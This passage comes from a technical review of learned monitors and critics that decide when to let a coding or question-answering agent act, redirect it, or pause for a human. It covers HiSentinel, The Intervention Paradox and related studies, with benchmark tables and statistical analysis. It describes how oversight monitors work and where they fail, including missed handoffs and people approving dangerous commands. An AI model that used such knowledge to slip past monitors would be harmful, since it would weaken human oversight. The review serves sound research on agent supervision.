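Trinh and colleagues trained the coding agent itself to ask. HiSentinel, a system from September 2026, leaves the agent unchanged and gives the decision to a separate language model with only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Before each action runs, this monitor reads the task, the trajectory so far and the proposed action, and then chooses one of three responses:

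- *allow*, which lets the action run;
- *redirect*, which blocks the action and gives the agent written advice;
- *pause*, which stops the run until the user answers a question.

HiSentinel redirected an agent that was repairing Sphinx, a documentation program. The task was to stop Sphinx from warning that documents were missing when an extension would generate them later, while keeping the warning for documents that really were missing. The agent proposed an edit that recognized generated documents but did nothing with them, so the code would still have reached the warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and asked for a correction based on the code. The agent reread the passage, moved the check ahead of the warning and solved the task, which it had failed without the monitor.

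Checking before execution gives the monitor a chance to catch the early, hidden errors that Zhao and colleagues described. But its input is limited to 16,384 tokens, which doesn't always cover the whole run. In one test on 50 tasks, 906 of its 1,869 calls exceeded that limit and lost some of the older text.

### Advice for the agent, questions for a person

When a redirect is available, the right comparison for a handoff changes. It's no longer enough that a person would do better than the agent alone, because advice might fix the problem without anyone's time. Write $V_R(h)$ for the expected outcome if the agent gets advice and tries again. Ignoring the cost of the extra tokens, a pause is worthwhile when

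$$V_H(h) - \max\big(V_A(h),\, V_R(h)\big) > \lambda$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's expected outcome is 40 points and λ is 10. For a faulty edit like the one in Sphinx, advice might raise the outcome to 70 and a person might raise it to 75. A policy that can only continue or call a person would interrupt, because the person adds 35 points, more than λ. If the policy can also redirect, the person adds only 5 points more than advice would, less than λ, so the policy would not interrupt them.

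In the earlier example of a page showing when each customer was "last active", the agent can't learn from advice whether the user meant logins or purchases. If advice leaves the outcome at 40 and the user's answer raises it to 80, the pause is worth it.

A needless pause also does more harm than a needless redirect, because it wastes the user's time, while an agent can often ignore needless advice and lose only some tokens. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable among redirects than among pauses, provided the monitor can distinguish steps that need a redirect from those that need a pause.

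### Labels for 6,923 decision points

HiSentinel builds a training set called SWE-Intervene from 6,923 moments just before an agent acted. About half come from Open-SWE-Traces and 16% from SWE-Hero, two collections of coding agents' trajectories. The other 34% come from sessions with real developers. The selection favours moments where the decision mattered, such as the step where an error began to spread, but it also includes moments when the agent was making reasonable progress or already repairing its own mistake.

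GPT-5.5 labelled each moment after reading the task, the history, the proposed action and what happened next. It was instructed to judge whether an intervention would make the task more likely to succeed, which is a stricter test than whether the action could be improved. It had to consider whether the problem seriously threatened the task, whether the agent had already begun to recover, and what the intervention would prevent or unblock. It could choose a pause only when the agent needed information, permission or a preference that it didn't have.

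Human reviewers then checked the 2,252 moments that GPT-5.5 had marked for intervention and rejected 570 (25.3%). They most often did so because the agent could recover from the imperfection, was already dealing with the problem, or would have been paused before it needed the answer. The remaining 1,682 interventions are equivalent to about a quarter of the dataset.

The review probably missed some labeling errors. Reviewers changed a label only when the trajectory clearly contradicted it, and they concentrated on interventions, so they were less likely to catch moments that GPT-5.5 allowed but should have interrupted. A monitor trained on these labels could learn to miss the same handoffs.

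The labels are also judgements made in hindsight. GPT-5.5 could read how a run went without an intervention, but nobody had rerun it with one, so the labels don't measure the difference an intervention would have made. Knowing that a run failed can make an ordinary earlier step look like the cause. Branching a sample of runs at the labelled moments, as described earlier, would test the labels directly.

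### Pause examples from real sessions

Standard benchmark trajectories contain few moments when an agent needs a person, so the researchers took additional pause examples from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). This dataset contains almost 18,000 everyday coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers chose to log their work. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

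The researchers looked for calls to Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool and kept only those where the agent couldn't make progress without an answer. They then removed the question and the answer, so HiSentinel had to work out from the earlier steps that the agent needed help. These examples are more realistic than complete issues from which a researcher has deleted information, because they come from working agents that lacked something and asked for it.

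However, they mostly train the monitor to stop where an agent had already decided to ask. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or pushed back in about half. Some of those corrections probably followed missed handoffs, where an early question would have prevented the mistake, but a search for AskUserQuestion calls can't find those cases.

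### A teacher that knows what happened next

HiSentinel is trained by *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's probabilities. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, reads the recorded continuation of the run. The student, which becomes the monitor, reads only what would be available before the action. If the continuation shows that a command failed silently and spoiled the next ten steps, the teacher can give intervention a high probability. The student then learns to give a similar probability from the earlier signs alone.

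Hindsight isn't always useful, since a run may fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the action in question. A *helpfulness gate* therefore admits the teacher's signal only when seeing the continuation improved its judgement. In simplified form, training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \mu\, g\, L_{\text{teacher}}$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is high when the student gives a low probability to the labelled choice of allow, redirect or pause. $L_{\text{teacher}}$ is high when the student disagrees with the teacher on the simpler question of whether to intervene at all. The gate $g$ is zero when hindsight didn't help. The weight $\mu$ never exceeds 0.25, so the labels remain the main influence. Training also softens the probabilities it compares, so a teacher's 90%, for example, counts as 75%.

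The examples built from AskUserQuestion calls get no teacher signal, and the student learns them from the labels alone. The events after such a call depend on the user's answer, so the record contains no evidence of how the agent would have managed without it.

The researchers first trained the monitor to choose an action, then froze that part and trained the monitor to write feedback. They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,345 examples, then *direct preference optimization* on 800 pairs of answers, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable. In the final evaluation, 76.8% of the feedback was grounded in the run and 73.5% gave the agent something it could act on.

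### How accurately it chooses

The table gives the 1.7B monitor's F1 scores on moments from SWE-Intervene outside its training data. The scores for "allow" are calculated from the published average of the three choices.

| Training | Allow | Redirect | Pause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.1 | 66.3 | 92.9 | 81.8 |
| No helpfulness gate | 83.9 | 61.1 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Teacher without hindsight | 78.6 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 77.2 |
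| No teacher | 82.2 | 60.3 | 86.7 | 76.4 |

The full method has the best average score, but a teacher without hindsight produced slightly better redirects. This is odd, because knowing what happened next should help most with recognizing an agent's errors. The pause score was eight points higher with the hindsight teacher, although the examples from AskUserQuestion never used that teacher's signal. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

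The high score for pauses is also surprising, given how many missing requirements the agents in HiL-Bench overlooked. The monitor may be recognizing pause examples by features unrelated to whether a pause is needed. Many of these examples come from conversations with real users, while most other examples come from automated runs, so the style of the record is a clue. Removing the agent's question may also leave a gap where the proposed action would normally be. A harder test would compare pauses only with allowed actions from the same SWE-chat sessions, written in the same format.

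### Effects on finished tasks

The researchers then ran the monitor alongside three coding agents on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Verified Mini, which Princeton HAL describes as a random subset of 50 Verified tasks. The second was 100 of the masked tasks from *Ask or Assume?*, which leave some details out of the issue.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, 50 tasks | Qwen3-Coder, 100 masked | Devstral, 50 tasks | Devstral, 100 masked |
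|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30% | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| Reflexion | 34% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Step-by-Step, 1.7B | 32% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| SWE-PRM, 1.7B | 20% | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| Steer, Don't Solve, 4B | 28% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| HiSentinel, 0.6B | 36% | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| HiSentinel, 1.7B | 44% | 33% | 30% | 27% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger monitor raised the resolved rate from 60% to 66% on the 50 tasks and from 58% to 61% on the masked ones. HiSentinel did better than the agent alone in all ten comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share tasks and baseline runs, but their agreement is still more convincing than any single result.

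The published token use with Qwen3-Coder rose from 0.29 to 0.43 million per task on the 50 tasks. HiSentinel alone processed about 382,000 tokens per task, so the published total probably leaves out many of the monitor's tokens. However, a 1.7B model needs far less compute per token than a large agent does.

### A critic that comments on a schedule

The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is also trained, but it gives feedback on a fixed schedule, every five or ten steps. It lists the agent's main errors and suggests a direction, without writing code or commands. The method has no separate option for consulting a person.

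In HiSentinel's test, adding this critic reduced the number of tasks Qwen3-Coder solved from 15 to 14 and increased Devstral's by two. Gandhi and colleagues had found much larger gains on all 500 Verified tasks, where their best trained critics added 5.6 to 16.0 points for six agents. The smaller test doesn't refute the larger one, because a real gain of 6 points would be only three tasks in 50 and the agents were different.

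Some of the critic's benefit also came without training. Alone, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution within its 150-step limit in only 36% of runs. With the trained 4B critic, it submitted one in 79% of runs, and its resolved rate rose by 14.2 points. An untrained critic of the same size raised the rate by 8.2 points, though part of that gain may have come from a fixed reminder, given after step 100, to submit soon. But with GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always submitted a solution anyway, the untrained critic lowered the resolved rate by 3.6 points, while the trained one raised it by 14.4.

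Gandhi and colleagues suggest training a critic to choose when to comment, and HiSentinel learns to do this. The 50-task comparison favours HiSentinel, but it doesn't show how much choosing when to comment helps, because the two systems differ in much more than timing, including their training data and the ability to block an action. A fairer test would compare HiSentinel giving feedback every five steps with HiSentinel choosing when to give it.

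### Beneficial and harmful interventions

The researchers also judged each intervention that Qwen3-Coder's 1.7B monitors made on the 50 tasks. Step-by-Step is a prompted check of individual actions, and SWE-PRM is an earlier method for correcting errors during a run. A rescued task is one the agent solved only with the monitor, and a lost task is one it solved only without it.

| Monitor | Interventions | Beneficial | Tasks rescued | Tasks lost |
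|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-Step | 24 | 1 (4%) | 1 | 0 |
| SWE-PRM | 284 | 3 (1%) | 1 | 6 |
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 (45%) | 8 | 1 |

Of HiSentinel's other interventions, 106 were neutral and 27 were harmful. SWE-PRM intervened slightly more often and did far worse, so frequency can't explain HiSentinel's advantage. The judgements relied on what was known before each intervention, to avoid crediting lucky outcomes. They therefore estimate quality, and only the counts of rescued and lost tasks measure changes in the result.

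HiSentinel intervened almost five times per task, and 55% of its interventions brought no benefit. That rate may be acceptable when the interventions are advice to a program. If every intervention were a question to the user, the user would face between two and three useless interruptions per task.

The prompted monitors are also a weak baseline, because they use the same very small models as HiSentinel. Gandhi and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3 8B, almost five times larger, followed the requested format in only 43.4% of its critiques and invented commands in 19.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to act as the critic, raised Qwen3-32B's score on Verified from 8.8% to 26.8%, while the best of the trained small critics raised it to 14.4%. Opus also raised the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28. HiSentinel's results show that a tiny model needs training for this job, but not whether a trained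 one would beat a large prompted model.

### How certain is the gain?

A *sign test* gives the probability that a result like eight rescues and one loss would arise by chance. The 41 tasks with the same outcome in both runs don't favour either side, so the test uses only the other nine. If the monitor made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a rescue or a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

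$$2 \times \frac{\binom{9}{8} + \binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = \frac{20}{512} \approx 0.039$$

This is just below the usual 5% threshold. If one of the eight rescues had been a loss, the split would have been 7 to 2 and the probability 18%.

Even in the most favourable case, with three tasks rescued and none lost, a rise from 15 to 18 solved tasks has a 25% probability of arising by chance. Reusing the monitor's calculations from one step to the next, a minor change meant to save computation, had a larger effect. The agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22, even though the monitor's choices differed on only 13 of 896 identical inputs.

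Reusing the calculations saved almost no time, so the researchers kept the version without reuse, which had solved more tasks. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but they made it using the same 50 tasks on which they report the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The two versions solved an average of 20 tasks, or 40%, compared with 30% for the agent alone.

Differences of this size are common between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on all 500 Verified tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation remained at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable next word. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. On 50 tasks, it would be about three times as large, or 2 to 6 points.

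This also weakens the evidence that hindsight raised the number of solved tasks. The agent solved 17 of the 50 tasks with a monitor trained without a teacher, and 18 with one whose teacher had no hindsight. But it also solved 18 with the complete monitor when the researchers reused calculations. Separating the effect of the training from noise would take more runs of each version.

### Who answered the pauses

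When HiSentinel paused the agent in these runs, the agent wrote a question and a language model answered it in place of a human user. This simulated human could see the complete issue, but not the fix or the hidden tests. It could give only the minimum needed to answer the question, and had to decline if the issue didn't contain an answer. These limits made it less likely than some simulated humans to reveal what the tests required.

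The other methods could consult the same simulated human but rarely did. HiSentinel also had a fixed budget of interventions and a required gap between them, so its intervention rate depends partly on hand-written limits. Claude Code similarly combines its classifier with a counter.

The total of 242 interventions combines redirects and pauses, so we can't tell from it how often the monitor called for a human. But pauses can have contributed very little on those 50 tasks, because the agent already had the complete issue and the simulated human had no further facts to offer. The rise from 30% to 44% therefore came almost entirely from automatic advice.

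The masked tasks are a better test of handoffs, because a pause there could supply a missing fact. If pauses worked well, the monitor should have helped more on these tasks than on the complete ones, but it helped less with all three agents. The gain was 10 points on masked tasks and 14 on complete ones with Qwen3-Coder, 8 and 10 with Devstral, and 3 and 6 with Claude. The tasks differ and the gaps are small, so this doesn't prove that the pauses failed, but redirects alone could have produced the monitor's whole gain.

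The untrained intent agent in *Ask or Assume?* added about 15 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the full set of masked tasks, while HiSentinel added 3 points for the newer Sonnet 4.6 on 100 of them. The comparison is rough because the two studies also used different limits on questions, but the larger gain came from a method designed solely to find missing information. Running HiSentinel on the masked tasks once with only redirects and once with only pauses would show what each contributes.

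Testing with real users is possible. *Wink*, the automatic correction system mentioned earlier, was tested in everyday use at its developers' company, where engineers intervened significantly less often in sessions with it than in sessions without it. This is evidence that redirects can reduce the demands on people, although fewer interventions could also mean that engineers overlooked more problems.

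### New agents and new benchmarks

HiSentinel helped three agents without being retrained for any of them. Across the 50 tasks, the net gain in solved tasks equaled 20% of those Qwen3-Coder had failed alone, compared with 13% for Devstral and 15% for Claude. The sample is small, but it shows no clear sign that the benefit disappears with a stronger agent.

The three agents may not all have been new to the monitor. Most of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code, so the training examples probably included Claude's work, and the teacher belonged to the same family as the agent that gained most. Gandhi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training an 8B critic only on trajectories from one model, CWM-32B. The critic added 3.6 points when used with Qwen3-Next and 2.6 with Qwen3-32B. Training it on Qwen trajectories instead added 6.2 and 1.8 points, so familiarity with the agent helped only with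 Qwen3-Next.

The evidence that HiSentinel works on new kinds of tasks is weaker. Both of its end-to-end tests involve repairing issues in the same group of Python projects. The researchers also tested the monitor on two sets of recorded runs it wasn't trained on. It gave the best results on RootSE, which tests whether a monitor can find where a run went wrong, and was among the best on R-Judge, which tests whether it can tell if an agent's behaviour was risky. These results show that some of its ability to recognize trouble carries over, but they don't measure whether intervening would have improved the outcome.

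Gandhi and colleagues also took a critic trained only on Python and tested it on 300 tasks in other languages. It raised the solve rate of each of two agents by 2.0 percentage points, or six tasks, a gain small enough to be chance.

Whether HiSentinel's results transfer to human users is untested, because a language model gave all the answers in the end-to-end tests. The real sessions behind the pause examples came from early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and they may not be typical users. The training also doesn't penalize pauses, so the monitor cannot learn which users would rather answer several questions than fix the code afterwards.

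## A direct comparison of a trained critic with simple rules

HiSentinel's evaluation lacked an important control, a monitor that interrupts equally often but at arbitrary steps. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) includes that control in its test of a trained *critic*, a second model that predicts whether the agent will fail. The critic interrupts the agent, which then continues without human help, and the comparison with simple rules uses question answering rather than software tasks. Much of the reasoning still applies to human handoff, because a trigger that calls a person must also choose when to interrupt.

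### The critic and its interruptions

The critic is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotpotQA, which ReHAC also used, and GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and other tools. They labeled each step by the outcome of the whole run, so a sensible first step counted as a sign of failure if the agent went wrong later.

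When the critic estimates the probability of failure to be above a threshold, normally 60%, it interrupts in one of two ways. *Rollback* undoes the agent's latest action and lets it try again. *Append* keeps the action but adds a warning that it may lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. Neither method gives the agent information about what is wrong. The critic can interrupt up to three times per run.

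On new questions, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen step from a failed run gets a higher failure score than one from a successful run, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A critic with 14 billion parameters did no better. The 1,372 steps in the test came from only 21 questions, so the figure is less reliable than it looks.

### Effects on three agents

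The table shows how often each agent succeeded alone and with four versions of the critic (rollback or append, each with and without a correction for overconfident predictions). ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, and the critic had no training on it.

| Tasks | Agent | Alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
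| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

MiniMax's drop in performance on the two question sets is far too large to be due to chance. On HotpotQA, the share of its runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because it used up its steps reacting to interruptions. Qwen sometimes did the same. When asked which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, it found the answer immediately, but the critic's interruption triggered a search, the search triggered another interruption, and the agent never submitted the name. In every spoiled run that Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent would have answered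 correctly within its first two steps without the critic.

The other losses are less certain. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 points on HotpotQA and 12 on GAIA, and all of GLM's losses are smaller. The critic's clearest success was with Qwen on ALFWorld, where the best of four versions added 2.8 points (p = 0.014). The evidence that the critic helped is modest, because this gain is below the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect there and was the best of four results.

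### Interrupting equally often at random

Vasudev and colleagues then compared the critic with simple rules, using Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA and rollback:

| When the agent is interrupted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, at the critic's own rate | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's prediction passes 0.6 | 51.0% |
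| When the critic's prediction passes 0.7 | 54.0% |

The fourth row is a *matched-rate baseline*, which interrupts at random as often as the critic does. It separates the effect of interrupting at all from the effect of choosing good moments. Accuracy was 57% with no interruptions, 49% with random interruptions, and 51% with the critic. Interrupting at random therefore lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the critic's timing reduced that loss by 2 points. Without this baseline, the drop from 57% to 51% could be mistaken for a sign of bad timing, although the critic's timing may have been slightly better than chance.

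The same baseline also helps prevent the opposite mistake of crediting a monitor's timing for a gain that comes from interruptions in general. If interruptions usually help, a monitor that interrupts at random will also beat an agent working alone. ReHAC's random baseline could rule out this explanation only on HotpotQA, where it happened to intervene at the same rate as the learned policy.

The 2 points are uncertain, however, because the critic scores 51.0% at a threshold of 0.6 in this comparison but 54.7% in the main results, with what appear to be the same settings. The higher figure would make its timing worth almost 6 points. Accuracy also fell from 51% at a threshold of 0.4 to 43% at 0.5, then returned to 51% at 0.6, which suggests several points of noise. The 54.0% result at the higher threshold has no random baseline at the same rate to compare it with.

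On HotpotQA, waiting until after step 5 to roll back did about as well as using the critic. But this rule can't spoil a run that would have ended correctly within two steps, so its 4-point loss may be due to chance. The rule did worse than the critic on ALFWorld, where Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 6.9–7.9% with rollbacks triggered by the critic. These results don't establish that the critic beats simple rules on HotpotQA or that waiting is a good rule elsewhere.

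Trained triggers did better in two later experiments that also held the rate of interruptions or false alarms fixed. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent outdated or missing observations in ALFWorld and trained a policy to decide when the harness should look at the environment again. It trained the policy on pairs of runs that branched from the same state, one with the fresh look and one without, so the labels measured the effect of interrupting. In 300 test runs, the policy rescued 11 and spoiled 2. A detector of faulty observations that interrupted about as often rescued 6 and spoiled none. The policy's net gain was larger by only three runs, which could be chance.

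The second experiment is on software tasks. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop runs on SWE-bench Verified that are likely to fail. They compared it with a rule that only counts steps, setting each to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens and the rule saved 11.4%. *Learn then Bet* lacked this kind of comparison. The trained monitor's advantage was in saving tokens, not in solving more tasks.

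### Hard tasks and bad runs

A critic can have a high AUROC even if it can't detect when a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two Django issues. One agent solved the first issue in nine of ten runs and the second in one of ten. A predictor that assigns a 10% chance of failure to every run of the first issue and 90% to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either issue, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten runs get the same score.

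On a large set of coding runs, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 without using the current run. Monitors that used the run reached only 0.50–0.55 within a task during the first few steps, but improved later, mainly with weaker agents. Vasudev and colleagues don't report a figure within questions, so their critic may have mostly learned which questions are hard.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, explain why the response to a failure should depend on its cause. If the issue is too hard for most models, another attempt will probably fail too, so it makes more sense to stop or ask a human. If the model is weak, a stronger one may succeed. Only a bad run, in which the model fails an issue it often solves, is a good reason to retry. A rollback triggered by a hard question therefore has the agent retry something it probably can't do. In their tests on SWE-bench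 Verified, reading the run added nothing measurable to knowing the issue's difficulty and the model's overall ability.

### The condition for benefit

Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, $r$ the share of those that interruptions rescue, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that they spoil. Interruptions change the success rate by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive only if the rescued runs outnumber the spoiled ones, which means that

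$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The rates $r$ and $d$ depend on both which runs the critic flags and what the interruption does to them, while AUROC measures only how well the critic distinguishes failing runs from successful ones. An interruption can fix a failing run or spoil a successful one, but only if the critic flags the run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fails 300 of 1,000 tasks. A critic flags 90% of the failing runs (270) and 10% of the successful ones (70), so about four in five of its flags are correct. Interrupting the flagged runs rescues one in ten of the failures (27) but causes half of the successes (35) to fail, so the agent now succeeds on 692 tasks instead of 700. The share of all failing runs rescued, $r$, is 9%, and the share of all successful runs made to fail, $d$, is 5%, so interruptions help only if the agent fails more than about 36% of the time. If the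 same agent failed half its tasks, the interruptions would rescue 45 runs and cause 25 to fail.

Even a perfect predictor would add only 30 successes in the original example, because the warning fixes so few failing runs. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this upper limit on HotpotQA by counting interruptions only on runs that had failed without them. Success rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, although no practical method always picks correctly.

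Improving the response to an alarm can therefore matter more than improving the alarm itself. When the monitor from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* stopped a run, restarting from scratch brought the resolved rate to 66.8%, barely above the 66.6% without interruptions. Restarting with the stopped run's edits available for the agent to use or ignore brought it to 71.8%. Both kinds of restart followed the same alarms, which used a looser threshold set to stop about a quarter of successful runs.

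### The pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interruptions before deploying a critic, to estimate the failure rate $p$, the fraction $r$ of failures that interruptions rescue, and the fraction $d$ of successes that they spoil. They advise switching the critic on only if $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$ by a safety margin. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and interruptions rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. The failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, so interruptions were expected to help, and in the full evaluation they helped slightly.

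On the pilot's own data, $pr$ is the fraction of all runs that the critic rescued, and $(1-p)d$ is the fraction that it spoiled. The condition therefore holds exactly when more pilot runs succeeded with the critic than without it. The separate rates are still useful because a net change near zero can result from many rescued runs and a similar number of spoiled ones.

A pilot of this size can detect a collapse like MiniMax's but not a change of a few points. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with 150 runs, of which interruptions rescued 16 and spoiled 9. If interruptions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time, even if repeated runs of the same task are treated as independent. Vasudev and colleagues also warn against applying rates from question answering to coding. In their only coding test, models wrote a patch in one attempt, without tools.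 Qwen solved 10% of those tasks alone and 8–10% with interruptions, while MiniMax solved none.

Some runs would appear rescued or spoiled even without a critic, because agents vary from run to run. Taking the better of two runs raises Qwen's HotpotQA score by 11 points, which implies that in about 11 of 100 questions, a second run succeeds where the first failed. In one set of 100 questions, the critic's interruptions appeared to rescue 7 runs and spoil 11. A pilot should also compare two sets of uninterrupted runs to measure this variation.

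A pilot also has to measure whether agents finish their tasks. *Wink* reports that agents recovered after 91% of single interventions, but "recovery" there means that the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps. Some of those agents would have recovered anyway, and others may still have failed the task.

### When a human answers

A person can do more than tell the agent to reconsider, so a handoff should be more likely to rescue the task. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of an interruption matters by restarting a coding agent from the same points with different critiques. The agent recovered within a few steps in 62.9% of cases with a specific critique, 42.0% with a generic one and 39.8% with none. HiSentinel's advice was also specific, and it rescued far more tasks than it lost. But in *RIPPLE*, a fluent critique that pointed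 in the wrong direction lowered recovery to 25.6%, so a hurried or mistaken answer from a person could also do harm.

An answer can also contain information the agent cannot work out itself. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 165 web tasks in which a simulated user added a missing requirement partway through. Depending on the model, this rescued 27 to 70 runs and spoiled 1 to 5. The comparison favors interruptions because the uninterrupted agents were judged on a requirement they never received. Still, it shows that when an interruption supplies a necessary fact, the balance of rescued to spoiled runs can be very different from that of the critic's warnings.

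Calls to a person also bring in the intervention cost, λ. With an average of $c$ handoffs per run, the condition becomes

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d > \lambda c$$

In the invented example, suppose each of the critic's 340 alarms goes to a person, with one alarm per run. The person rescues 60% of the flagged failures (162) and spoils 2 of the 70 flagged successes. The net gain is 160 tasks, or 47 points per call if a solved task is worth 100 points. Calling the person on 340 random runs would gain only about 54 tasks. If a better agent failed only 5% of its tasks, the same critic would make 140 calls for a net gain of about 24 tasks, or 17 points per call. Most of those calls would be false alarms that waste the person's time but don't harm the task.

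The condition for benefit still holds after this change, once it includes λ. A matched-rate baseline is also still necessary, because a person may help at almost any step and make a poor trigger look good. Accurate prediction still doesn't guarantee prevention, because people often approve dangerous commands when prompted.

The paper's measured rates of rescue and spoiling don't apply to handoffs to a human, and neither does the low ceiling on what interruptions can achieve. Its advice to run the agent twice rather than interrupt it also needs new evidence, because a second run can't supply a fact that only the user knows. The advice to avoid interrupting during the first steps may be wrong for clarifying questions, since Gulati and colleagues found that answers about the goal were most valuable early on.

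A critic that mainly recognizes hard tasks might also be more useful for deciding when to hand a task to a person than when to roll back, if the person can solve what the agent can't. Recognizing hard tasks may not require watching the run. Shi and Assunção measured an issue's difficulty by the share of other models that fail it, and this measure predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92 before the agent had taken a step. Most new tasks have no record of other models' attempts, but a team could estimate difficulty from the request and assign the hardest tasks to a developer from the start.

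A test of a trained handoff trigger would need to have people answer at the steps it picks, at an equal number of random steps, and at the steps a fixed trigger picks. It would also need to record the results and the time people spend. The number of requests per day should be realistic, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.
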